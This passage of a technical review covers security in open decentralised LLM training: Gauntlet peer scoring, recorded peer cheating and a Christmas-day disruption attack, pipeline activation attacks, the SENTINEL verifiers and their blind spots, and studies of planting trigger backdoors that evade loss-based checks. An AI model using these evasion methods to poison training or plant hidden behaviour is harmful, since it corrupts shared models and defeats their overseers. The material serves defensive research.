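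Finally, the software gives each of the *G* highest-scoring peers a weight of 1/*G* in the average and everyone else zero. The validator includes these *G* peers in its quick checks every round, so a peer that goes offline soon loses its place to the next-highest scorer.

Peers could combine the updates differently on their own machines, but their copies of the model would then drift from the validator's and their scores would fall. An earlier version of the system allowed some drift, but Lidin and colleagues dropped this because they could no longer tell whether a low score came from a bad update or from a mismatch between the peer's copy and the validator's.

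### Templar-1B: 20,000 rounds with strangers

Templar-1B was the first large test, with *G* = 15 over 20,000 rounds. The validators scored five peers per round. Learn Bittensor says that about 200 graphics cards took part and that each round lasted 84 seconds. At that rate, the whole run would have taken about 19 days.

The team compared Templar-1B with a model of the same size that it trained centrally with AdamW. The AdamW run used 15 workers, each processing 400,000 tokens per round, for a total of 120 billion tokens. Templar-1B's loss fell faster in the first half, which suggests that peers were processing extra data or had tuned their settings. By the end, the two models were almost equal. Both scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, Templar-1B scored 71.4 percent and the AdamW model 71.9. On ARC-Easy, a set of school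 science questions, Templar-1B scored 59.2 percent and the AdamW model 58.9.

These results show that strangers with their own code can train a small model about as well per round as a controlled group. They are weaker evidence about data efficiency, because nobody knows how much data the peers used. Lidin and colleagues estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens, so the open run may have needed up to two-thirds more data for the same result.

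Peers may also learn to optimize for the test. The loss score rewards an immediate fall in the loss, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that some peers tuned their settings to achieve this. The settings that lower the loss most in one round may not produce the best model after 20,000 rounds.

The team also simulated three peers: a standard one, one that processed twice as much data, and one that paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The ratings soon placed the peer that processed more data at the top and the outdated one at the bottom. This is good evidence that the ratings detect extra effort and one kind of unintentional fault, but none of the simulated peers was trying to do harm.

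### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was 60 times larger. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* announced that the run had begun on September 12, and the final report followed in March 2026. Anyone could join without approval, but a peer needed at least eight B200s (powerful data-center graphics cards) to be competitive. With SparseLoCo's compression, each exchange took about 70 seconds.

The software accepted at most 20 peers per round. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs added to the model, so the filter rejected almost a third. The rejected submissions failed the checks, were of low quality, or looked like copies. Because the average number accepted was well below 20, many of the rejected peers probably had faulty submissions rather than losing their places to better ones. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many peers were suspected of copying,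 or how many honest peers the filter rejected by mistake.

The figure of 70 participants counts registrations on the blockchain. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound, since a registration can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can hold several registrations, so there could be fewer than 70 independent people or companies.

Open membership made the run harder to plan. Fewer peers took part than expected, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps midway through to give the model time to reach its data target. If the validator detected that peers had become faster, the team gave them less time for each round. The total of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate because peers send only updates. Covenant AI infers the amount of data from the number of peers, the expected batch size and a correction for failed uploads. Before any correction, the expected batch size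 and the average number of contributors over the run's 6,190 rounds would give about 1.2 trillion tokens.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against INTELLECT-1, Psyche's Consilience and two models trained in data centers. The data-center models were Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompt.

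| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Type of training | Vetted run | Vetted run | Open run | Data center | Data center |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
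| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scores higher than both earlier internet-trained models on every test, but both are weak baselines. Consilience scores 24.2 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, which is no better than guessing because each question has four possible answers. INTELLECT-1 has a seventh as many parameters as Covenant-72B. The comparison with the data-center models is more informative. Covenant-72B scores higher than K2 on three of the seven tests and higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two.

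Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in their data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of tokens. They suspect that the remaining gaps come mainly from the data and recipes, not from training over the internet. They may be right, but these differences could also explain the results where Covenant-72B is ahead. Its MMLU score was 62.5 percent, below both data-center models, until a final training phase on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text raised it to 67.1 percent. About a quarter of that text was instructions, so the lead on MMLU may come more from the choice of data than from the open run.

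The baselines are also old. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and K2's technical report from January 2025. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been happy with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". By late 2026 the model is far behind the best ones. The benchmarks show that no attacker crippled the run, but not how many tried.

### Cheating and attacks on record

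The clearest report of an attack concerns Templar before Covenant-72B. According to Learn Bittensor, somebody discovered on a Christmas Day that they could disrupt the whole project by sending updates with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and strengthened their defences afterwards. Learn Bittensor doesn't give the year or describe the damage to the model.

Most of the other recorded misbehaviour looks like greed or bad luck. Learn Bittensor lists peers that copied updates, peers whose updates helped only on their own data, and peers that earned a high rating and then switched off their machines while the rewards kept coming. Covenant AI reports that some peers in the Covenant-72B run fell out of sync or uploaded at the wrong time, and the team changed the reward rules to discourage this. The validator is supposed to detect such faults, but it sometimes ran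 out of memory, which could leave honest peers out of sync.

Paid contributors look hard for loopholes. When the team later launched Crusades, a separate competition with prizes, participants "broke it" within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, and the team had to start again with a new version.

Neither paper reports a staged attack. The open runs are still better evidence than a simulation in one respect, since real strangers with money at stake had months to look for ways to cheat. But peers who want rewards have a reason to keep the model improving, or at least to appear to, so the runs are much weaker evidence of how Gauntlet would handle a saboteur willing to lose the rewards.

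### One bad update is enough to get through

Lidin and colleagues concede two gaps in Gauntlet. One is that a peer can send a single bad update before the validator downgrades it.

This gap is wider because the validator doesn't score every contribution. In Templar-1B, it scored five randomly chosen peers per round while 15 contributed, so at least ten of the 15 updates entered the model each round based only on the peer's record. Covenant-72B's validator also scored only some of the peers in each round. If it had scored five of 24, an attacker with a good record could have attacked for about five rounds on average before the validator tested one of its updates.

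One bad result may not remove the attacker either. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and an attacker has built up a *μ* of 0.6. After one lost comparison, *μ* falls to 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44. The attacker's OpenSkill rating will fall too, but both measures change gradually so that one unlucky round doesn't remove an honest peer. BTARD, by contrast, bans a peer after one proven offence.

The loss score also missed one of the simplest attacks in Templar-1B. The validator took the sign of an update before testing it, to match the way the run applied updates, so a peer could enlarge its whole update without changing its score. Lidin and colleagues' claim that badly scaled updates often score poorly therefore can't apply to updates enlarged this way. Only the run's separate limit on the length of each update stopped this attack.

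With that limit in place, a single bad update does only modest harm. The remaining danger is a group of peers that behave well until they hold several of the 15 or 20 places, then attack in the same round. In Covenant-72B, an average of three places per round were empty, so such a group might have gotten in without outperforming the honest peers.

### Malice that the score does not detect

The other gap is malicious behaviour that the incentive system doesn't detect. A peer can add something harmful to an honest update. Suppose the honest update lowers the loss by 0.0020 and the harmful addition raises it by 0.0001. The combined score is 0.0019, and measurement noise could easily hide the difference. A backdoor might not raise the loss on ordinary text at all.

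The freedom that the team cites as a reason for scoring also makes this gap harder to close. Gauntlet lets peers choose extra data and write their own code, so an unusual update doesn't prove bad intent. In a run like BTARD's, every peer must use prescribed data, so the same update would fail a check that recomputes it. A run could combine the two methods by recomputing some updates exactly, but peers would then have to give up the freedom that Gauntlet was built to reward.

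### After March 2026

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a month after publishing its report. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming that nobody did. Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets and used large token sales to pressure the company. Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, denied having the power to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

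Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness of paying peers for useful work, since they may leave if the payments stop. Dare said the team would continue decentralized training elsewhere. The Covenant-72B model remains available because the team released its weights under an open licence.

Training on Templar's old subnet continued in a different form. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition from June 2 to August 10, 2026, in which participants submitted whole models instead of updates. Each challenger started from the current best model, trained it further with any data and method, and had to beat it on the same sample of text. The organisers used a statistical test to check that the improvement in average loss was larger than 0.0015 and unlikely to be luck. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels, and each winner became the new best model.

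The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but it scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1 percent. The winning model's documentation doesn't identify the training data or mention any check for leaked test questions, and it includes a warning that nobody has independently reproduced the results.

The competition fixes one of Gauntlet's two security gaps but makes the other worse. The organisers test every model before it takes over, so a crude attack would fail at once. But each winning model replaces every weight instead of being averaged with honest work. A malicious participant who improved the loss by the required margin could put anything else into the model, and later participants would build on it.

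## Split the model and put trusted verifiers between the parts

A peer in Covenant-72B needed eight data-center cards to be competitive, largely because it had to hold and train the whole model. Pipeline parallelism reduces the hardware each peer needs by giving it only one stage of the model. In an example by Dolatabadi and colleagues, one stage of a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, which fits on a single 24-gigabyte card.

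The drawback of splitting the model is that each peer must rely on numbers from a stranger in the previous stage. The fifth defence therefore routes everything passed between stages through machines the organiser trusts, which look for signals that seem wrong.

### Smaller machines, and weights that nobody holds

Slow home connections hinder splitting a model less than one might expect, and the problem shrinks as models grow. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. If a layer is *n* numbers wide, the computation grows roughly with *n*³, but the activations sent between machines grow only with *n*². Doubling the width means about eight times the computation and four times the data, so a card spends a smaller share of its time waiting.

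In their tests at 500 megabits per second, a GPU running layers the size of BERT's was busy only 18 percent of the time. With layers the size of GPT-3's, this rose to 82 percent, or 60 percent with a network delay typical of links between continents. The GPUs were V100s, an older type, and a faster GPU would spend a larger share of its time waiting.

According to Pluralis, splitting the model also keeps any one participant from taking all of it. A peer holds only one stage, though it could still collect the others over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes to prevent this by regularly transforming the stages so that copies taken at different times don't work together. In a simple example, the system doubles every number that one stage sends and halves the weights that receive them. The model gives the same results, but an old copy of the second stage no longer works with a new copy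 of the first. In training, the transforms add 1.6 percent to the running time and less than 1 percent to memory use.

Pluralis wants to prevent extraction mainly so that a run can pay its contributors, since people have little reason to pay for a model that any participant can copy. It also raises the question of who could switch off a model that nobody can extract. The transforms might not stop someone who ran a peer in every stage at once, since that person would presumably hold a matching set of parts. Pluralis-8B had only seven stages, so the claim that nobody can extract a model depends heavily on stopping one person from posing as several.

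### SWARM: a pool of peers for every stage

An ordinary pipeline assigns each stage of the model to one machine, so it runs only as fast as its slowest machine and stops if any machine drops out. SWARM assigns each stage to a pool of peers that can replace one another.

Programs called trainers move the data. A trainer takes a small batch of text, looks up which peers currently serve the first stage, and sends the batch to one of them. When the result comes back, the trainer passes it to a peer in the second stage, and so on through the last stage, then back through the stages in reverse order. Trainers don't need a graphics card. Each trainer picks the peer to which it has given the least total processing time so far, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a peer doesn't respond, the trainer sends the batch to another peer in the same stage and stops using the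 unresponsive one until it announces itself again. Peers in a stage then average their weight gradients in the usual way.

A stage can still lose too many of its peers. To correct this, the peers compare the queues at all stages every few minutes, and one peer moves from the least busy stage to the busiest and downloads that stage's weights. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with a 32-hour record of real arrivals and departures. Without rebalancing, the system processed 83 percent as much as a perfectly balanced one over the whole period, but only 45 percent as much in the last hour. With rebalancing every five minutes, the figures were 96 and 89 percent.

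SWARM's main test ran for about four weeks on 400 cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time, each with one T4, a modest graphics card. The model had 1 billion parameters but reused its layers, so it took as much computation as one with 13 billion. Its loss fell at about the same rate as in an ordinary run on 128 much faster cards. This is strong evidence that SWARM copes with machines that fail. But a trainer drops a peer only when it stops responding, so a peer that quickly returns false numbers still gets as much work as its speed allows.

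### One false activation in a four-stage pipeline

Suppose each of four stages multiplies its input by a single weight, which is 2. If the first input is 1, the stages output 2, 4, 8 and 16. The correct answer is 15, so the model's answer is 1 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for every weight is 8, and each peer lowers its weight a little.

Now the peer at stage 2 reverses the sign of its output.

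| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, all honest | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Output, stage 2 malicious | 2 | −4 | −8 | −16 |
| Weight gradient, all honest | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight gradient, stage 2 malicious | −248 | −248 | 248 | 248 |

The final answer is now 31 too low instead of 1 too high. The honest peer at stage 1 receives a gradient that is 31 times too large and points the wrong way. The honest peers at stages 3 and 4 adjust their weights in the right direction but 31 times too far. All three calculate correctly with the numbers they receive.

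A subtler attack can also shift the blame. If stage 2 sends 4.1 instead of 4, the outputs of stages 2, 3 and 4 are off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A check that allowed errors of up to 0.15 would pass the malicious peer and flag the honest one after it.

The averaging rules from data parallelism don't help here, because eight peers serving the same stage each work on different text. The next stage needs the activations for the text it is processing, not a median of all eight. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that activations vary more with the data than gradients do, and that a defence would have to act at every transfer between stages instead of once per step.

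A robust rule, such as the median, could still combine the weight gradients within each stage, but random routing makes it less useful against false activations. If one of eight peers at stage 2 is malicious, about an eighth of the batches that reach each peer at stage 3 are bad. Each stage 3 peer adds up the gradients from all its batches, so all eight gradient vectors contain some of the error, and taking their median doesn't remove it.

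### Let each stage repeat the work of the one before

Lu and colleagues tested two simple attacks on six-machine pipelines that trained existing models, such as GPT-2, further. The first and last machines were trustworthy. In the forward attack, one stage reversed the sign of its activations. In the backward attack, it replaced the gradients with random numbers.

At an attack rate of 70 percent, the forward attack raised the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on WikiText from 40 to 2,504, and the backward attack raised it to 788. At 30 percent the results were erratic, and some attacked models scored better than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had trained for too long and memorised their data. Small differences in their results are therefore hard to interpret, but the forward attack clearly did damage at 70 percent.

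Their defence gives every stage a second copy of the previous stage's layers. Each stage passes on both its input and its output, and the next stage repeats the calculation to check the output. A malicious stage could get around this by making up an input and calculating the correct output from it. To prevent this, each stage also sends its output directly to the stage two places later, which compares it with the input reported by the stage in between.

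If the check fails, the accuser may be lying. Lu and colleagues route all traffic through a trusted central server, which narrows the possible culprits to the accused stage and its accuser. The server then skips both for that batch and connects the stages on either side. Under attack, OPT-350M, another language model, reached a perplexity of 19 on scientific abstracts with this defence and 602 without it. Without an attack, it reached 23. The defended model probably did better than the one trained without an attack because skipping layers at random also reduces memorisation.

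Lu and colleagues derive their 100 percent detection rate from a logical argument rather than a measurement. The argument assumes that only one stage is malicious. If two neighbouring stages collude, the second can choose not to report the first. The check also requires the two results to be equal, which is a problem when volunteers have different graphics cards.

Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating the work halves a run's speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in their example. Each peer must also hold two stages instead of one, which removes part of the reason for splitting the model. Checking a random sample would take less computation, but Dolatabadi and colleagues reject this because some attacks on a pipeline do serious damage within a few steps.

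### How SENTINEL decides that a signal looks wrong

SENTINEL, which Pluralis published in March 2026, places verifier nodes between the stages. They compare each signal with what the stage it came from usually sends, without repeating any of the work. In SWARM, the trainers can also act as verifiers, since all activations and gradients already pass through them.

For every stage, a verifier keeps a running average *m* of the activations:

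*m*(new) = *β*·*m* + (1 − *β*)·*h̄*

Here *h̄* is the average of the latest activations from the stage's peers, and *β* is 0.9. If an entry's running average is 2.0 and its latest value is 3.0, the new average is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1. Gradients have their own running average, with *β* at 0.8. Because the averages mix many texts, SENTINEL can test whether a signal is typical of its stage but not whether it is correct for a particular text.

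The verifier measures the distance between a signal and the running average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between matching entries. It reacts when a peer sends values that are too large.
- The normalised Euclidean distance first rescales both signals to the same mean and spread, then adds up the squared gaps. It reacts to a changed pattern even if the size is normal.
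- The sign flip ratio is the share of entries with the opposite sign.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance compares how the values are distributed. It measures how far the values of one signal would have to move to match the distribution of the other, along several random directions.

A signal is suspicious if any of its four distances falls outside the usual range for that distance. To set each range, the verifier takes the distances from the past 100 steps and finds their quartiles, the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of them lie. If these are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the middle half spans 0.3. With the conventional multiplier of 1.5, the verifier accepts distances within 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 of the median, so from 0.55 to 1.45. It then adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare, typically below 1 percent. The lower limit can catch a lazy peer that sends back something close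 to the running average, because its distance would be unusually small.

When a verifier flags an activation, it marks the batch as tainted for the later verifiers so that they don't blame honest peers for bad input. The later verifiers don't count anomalies in that batch as violations by their own peers, and they leave the batch out of their averages. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their stored average, or with zeros in the SWARM version, where zeros made training more stable. The peers keep working without any sign of the problem. Verifiers ban a peer for repeated violations, or immediately for an extreme one.

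In a test with a mixture of attacks, using all four distances together gave a lower loss than using any one alone. The loss was 3.83 with all four, 3.88 with only the mean absolute difference, and above 6 with any of the others alone. The memory of past steps is also important. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared signals only with the current average, 77 percent of the peers that SENTINEL flagged were honest.

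### What SENTINEL caught

Most of the tests used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages with eight peers each. After 1,000 steps without attacks, two of the eight peers in each attacked stage could turn malicious, though only a quarter of the attackers acted at the same time. The attacks included constant values, random numbers, reversed signs, signals from 100 steps earlier and noise modelled on the "a little is enough" attack.

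Without a defence, false activations were as dangerous as false gradients. A normal run ended with a loss of about 3.82, but sending zeros as activations raised it to 11.76, and sending old activations raised it to 7.68. SENTINEL, which repeats none of the peers' calculations, kept the loss between 3.81 and 3.84 in all 12 activation attacks on the same dataset.

Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accused peers that are guilty) and recall (the share of guilty peers that are caught). Their headline figure of over 90 percent fits many of the tests with one kind of attack at a time. The scores were lower when different peers used different attacks:

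| Model | Peers | Steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 128, simulated | 5,000 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.6B | 128, simulated | 30,000 | 76.0% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| 4B | 176, simulated | 5,000 | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| 0.6B, false gradients only | 128 cloud machines | 2,500 | 100% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| 0.6B, both kinds | 128 cloud machines | 2,500 | 100% | 66.7% | 80.0% |

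The test with 4 billion parameters is less impressive than its size suggests, because its 176 peers were simulated on eight graphics cards and the model saw only about half a billion tokens. SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers, though the loss ended at 3.71, close to the 3.67 of a run without attacks. The most realistic test ran SWARM on 128 separate cloud machines, with 32 trainers as verifiers. In that test, SENTINEL banned no honest peers and kept training on course, while the undefended run failed.

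Across more than 75 attack setups, SENTINEL caught the most damaging attacks most reliably. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the attacks it misses do little harm, and they support this with a proof. An attacker can change a signal by at most

*ε* = *τ* / (*L*·(1 + *γ*))

without being noticed, where *τ* is the detection threshold, *L* is how strongly the distance measure reacts to a change, and *γ* is the malicious share of the stage. Training then ends near a point where it would normally stop, and the possible error is proportional to *τ*. The proof assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler optimizer than the AdamW of the experiments, and "proportional" doesn't mean small.

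Some of the missed attacks did noticeable harm. When malicious peers reversed the signs of a random 1 percent of their gradient entries, SENTINEL caught none of them, and the loss ended at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which raised perplexity by 19 percent. Training the same model for six times as many steps lowered its loss by 0.47, so the increase from the attack was about a third the size of that improvement. SENTINEL probably misses these attacks because gradient entries are tiny and scatter around zero, so a reversed entry looks much like a normal one.

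The settings also don't transfer perfectly. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL detected none of the noise added to the signals. When attackers sent old activations, it detected all of them, but five of every eight peers it flagged were honest.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the defence, kept its own running average and drifted slowly away from it. SENTINEL caught every such peer, but the drift was strong enough to raise an undefended model's loss to 7.78, so the test doesn't show what an attacker that drifted more slowly could do. Coordination also helps attackers. Detection stayed accurate when up to 60 percent of them acted at once, but false accusations rose sharply beyond that.

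### How much of the run has to be trusted

The verifiers must be honest, since they can read and change every signal. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the organiser to run them, which is affordable. They estimate that renting a verifier costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains one stage of the 4-billion-parameter model. They leave volunteer verifiers to future work.

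SENTINEL also requires every peer in the first stage and the last two to be honest. A peer in the first stage could change the text, and one in the last could falsify the loss, without the verifiers between the stages detecting anything unusual. In a run with 16 stages of eight peers each, 24 of the 128 peers would have to be honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues also recommend at least one trusted peer in each of the other 13 stages, in case the volunteers leave. An organiser who supplied all 37 of these peers would provide 29 percent of the machines. More volunteers wouldn't reduce this share by much, because every batch has to pass through the first and last stages, which would soon become a bottleneck.

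Training also has to start with only honest peers, so that the running averages begin from good data. About 1,000 steps were enough in the tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that organisers often begin in private anyway until training is stable. This honest-only phase would be a small part of a long run, and seems the easiest condition to meet.

The hardest condition to guarantee is that malicious peers make up less than half of every stage. A run could have few attackers overall and still have one bad stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if the software assigns peers to stages at random, all stages have an honest majority with probability at least 1 − *ε*, as long as the number of malicious peers is at most

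*dp*/2 − *p*·√((*d*/2)·ln(*p*/*ε*))

where *p* is the number of stages, *d* is the number of peers in each, and *ε* here is the accepted risk. For 13 open stages with eight peers each and a risk of 1 percent, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing even for a single attacker. To tolerate 25 percent malicious peers at that risk, each stage would need 58 peers.

The formula is cautious, but attackers can still gather in one stage by chance. If each peer has a 25 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of the 13 stages has four or more attackers among its eight peers is 79 percent. At 10 percent malicious, it is about 6 percent. The experiments avoided this by placing a fixed number of attackers in each stage. SWARM's rebalancing also sends newcomers to the busiest stage rather than a random one, so attackers who join together when one stage is short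 of peers could end up in the same stage.

Losing the majority in a stage would be serious because if the verifiers flag more than half of its peers at once, SENTINEL treats this as a change in training itself and drops the accusations. Random routing adds a related danger. A missed attacker in a fixed grid affects the peers in its own row, but in SWARM every trainer eventually sends it work, so it can distort all the trainers' averages until the trainers accuse every honest peer in the stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues noticed this risk while building the SWARM version and left it for further study.

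SENTINEL also doesn't check the averaging within a stage. A peer could send correct activations but a false weight gradient, so the run needs a second defence, such as BTARD. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with two robust averaging rules and found that they didn't interfere with each other, but the attackers in that test tampered only with the signals between stages. The paper also leaves out backdoors.

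### IOTA and Node0

Two open projects have split a model among strangers with much weaker checks. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which the company Macrocosmos designed for Bittensor, the blockchain that also hosted Templar. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns each peer a layer. Validators pick a peer at random, rerun part of its work and accept the work if their results are close enough to the peer's. Peers don't know when a validator is checking them. They earn a fixed amount for each batch they process, and unlike in Gauntlet, they gain nothing by changing the method.

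IOTA also checks the averaging within a layer. It cuts the weights into one piece for every pair of peers, and both members of a pair average the same piece. If one returns a false average, it won't match the result from an honest partner. With 50 peers there are 1,225 pieces, and if ten of the peers cheat, both partners are dishonest for only 45 pieces, or about 4 percent. The check can catch false averages, but not false weights that a peer uploads before the averaging, because both partners will average them correctly.

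To catch false activations, Quinque and colleagues propose recording each batch's route and loss, and suspecting peers whose batches have an unusually high loss. They tested this only in a toy simulation with 25 peers and no language model, where each malicious peer raised the loss by 10 percent. Most of the attacks that SENTINEL missed were far weaker than that. The method also can't detect a peer that sends correct activations but false gradients, because false gradients don't raise the loss of the current batch. Macrocosmos left the method out of its first release, planned for June 2025, and the paper reports no attacks on a real run.

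Node0 was Pluralis's public run in 2025, before Pluralis-8B. According to Snewin, 303 active participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens in just over three weeks. They used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, many on connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The loss fell to 2.75, similar to the loss in a comparison run at a single site.

Node0 shows that home computers can train a model too large for any one of them to hold, but it had almost no protection against a malicious peer. An authorisation server admitted participants, and the only verification, which Snewin calls weak, was a check that they ran unaltered code. It didn't examine the numbers they sent. Snewin writes that Pluralis should eventually add checks at each stage and an averaging method that tolerates malicious peers.

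## Can a patient attacker plant hidden behaviour?

SENTINEL misses some weak attacks, but Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this a minor problem because such attacks have a "negligible impact" on training. However, researchers at Gensyn, which also works on decentralised training, warn in *Backdoor in the Middle* that learning-based verification "may not provide any security" against an attacker who plants a backdoor.

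Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of harm. A saboteur wants to raise the loss, so an attack that leaves it normal has failed, whether or not anyone noticed. Disruptive attacks that are too weak to detect therefore generally do little damage.

A backdoor does its harm only on inputs that contain the trigger. If a share *p* of all texts contains it, the average loss is

(1 − *p*) · *L*(ordinary texts) + *p* · *L*(texts with the trigger)

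If one text in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on those texts by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001, which is far too little to notice. An attacker would probably choose a trigger that appears in none of the test texts, so the measured loss might not change.

The convergence proofs for BTARD and SENTINEL don't rule out backdoors. They show that training gets close to a point where small changes no longer improve the ordinary loss. A large model probably has many such points, some with a backdoor and some without, and the proofs don't show which kind training will reach. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors as a separate, unsolved threat.

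### One participant against two checks

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single participant can plant a backdoor while several parties fine-tune a model together. The experiments used three safety-trained language models. The attacker wanted the shared model to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger.

The server had two defences. One rejected updates that made the model worse at its task, and the other sent harmful requests to each submitted model to see whether the model would answer them. Both worked well against crude attacks. When the attack used a trigger, they detected only 7 percent of the malicious submissions, and the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time without making the model worse at its task. In an earlier version of the study, with Llama-2 and Llama-3, Tang and colleagues used a few attackers and succeeded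 over 70 percent of the time, with a detection rate below 5 percent.

Like Gauntlet's loss score, the first defence accepts an update if it is useful. The experiment shows that an update can be both useful and malicious. The second defence tests directly for bad behaviour, but is unlikely to find any if the server doesn't know the trigger.

### One stage out of four

An attacker in the middle of a pipeline sees neither the text nor the model's answers. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor. They split Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The peers then fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance.

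Another model classified the answers to dangerous requests as safe or unsafe. The share of safe answers was 80 percent without the trigger, about the same as after fine-tuning with no attacker, and 6 percent with the trigger.

The attack worked best when the attacker changed its stage gradually. The validation loss barely rose, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60 percent of dangerous requests after later safety training. When the attacker made the same change all at once, the validation loss jumped and the safety training erased the backdoor.

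The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. First, the attacker was the only peer in its stage. In a run like Pluralis-8B, it would share the stage with other peers, and averaging its weights with those of seven honest peers would reduce its change to an eighth. The attacker could compensate with a larger change, but a robust averaging rule would be more likely to limit it.

Second, the attacker knew the starting model and could prepare the change in advance. In pretraining, the starting weights are random, so the attacker has no working model to prepare the change on. Ersoy and colleagues also didn't test any defence that operates during training, so Gensyn's warning about verification is a reasonable inference that their experiments didn't measure.

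### Unwanted behaviour in correct answers

INTELLECT-2 let strangers generate answers but not update the weights. But a model can also learn unwanted behaviour from the answers it is trained on. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Three honest participants and one malicious one shared their answers, and each trained its own model on all of them.

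The reward depended only on the format and on whether the final answer was correct, so it also reinforced anything irrelevant or harmful that a correct answer contained. Within about 40 rounds, the honest participants' models were adding a phrase chosen by the attacker to almost all their answers. In other tests, they learned a false equation about 90 percent of the time, or used the attacker's software library in more than half of their programs.

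Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks how likely the shared model would be to generate a given answer, much like one of INTELLECT-2's checks, and the other uses a language model to judge the answer. The defences stopped every attack except one that made answers correct but needlessly long.

This is encouraging, but the planted behaviour had no secret trigger, so anyone who read the answers could have seen it. A backdoor with a secret trigger might be harder to plant this way if the organiser chooses the problems, as in INTELLECT-2, because the trigger would have to appear in those problems.

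### CHORUS: test how an update behaves

CHORUS is the most successful defence against backdoors tested in this setting so far. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues developed it for groups that fine-tune a model without a central server (*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Each peer trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed base model, and averages it with its neighbours' adapters.

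In the main tests, 16 peers with three neighbours each fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B for 24 rounds. One peer was malicious and tried to make the others' models refuse any request that contained its trigger. Without a defence, its neighbours' models ended up refusing an average of 48 to 63 percent of such requests, depending on the model and dataset. Honest peers also passed the backdoor on. In the test that Biswas and colleagues followed round by round, the neighbours' refusal rate looked normal for about ten rounds and then climbed steeply, so a group that checked only the early rounds would have missed the attack.

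With CHORUS, each peer runs two tests on every adapter it receives before averaging. In the first, the peer writes a prompt with a few worked examples, one of which pairs a random word with a refusal, and then asks a harmless question containing the same word. A model with a backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more often than one with a clean adapter, even though the word isn't the attacker's trigger. All the peers that received the adapter share their results and vote.

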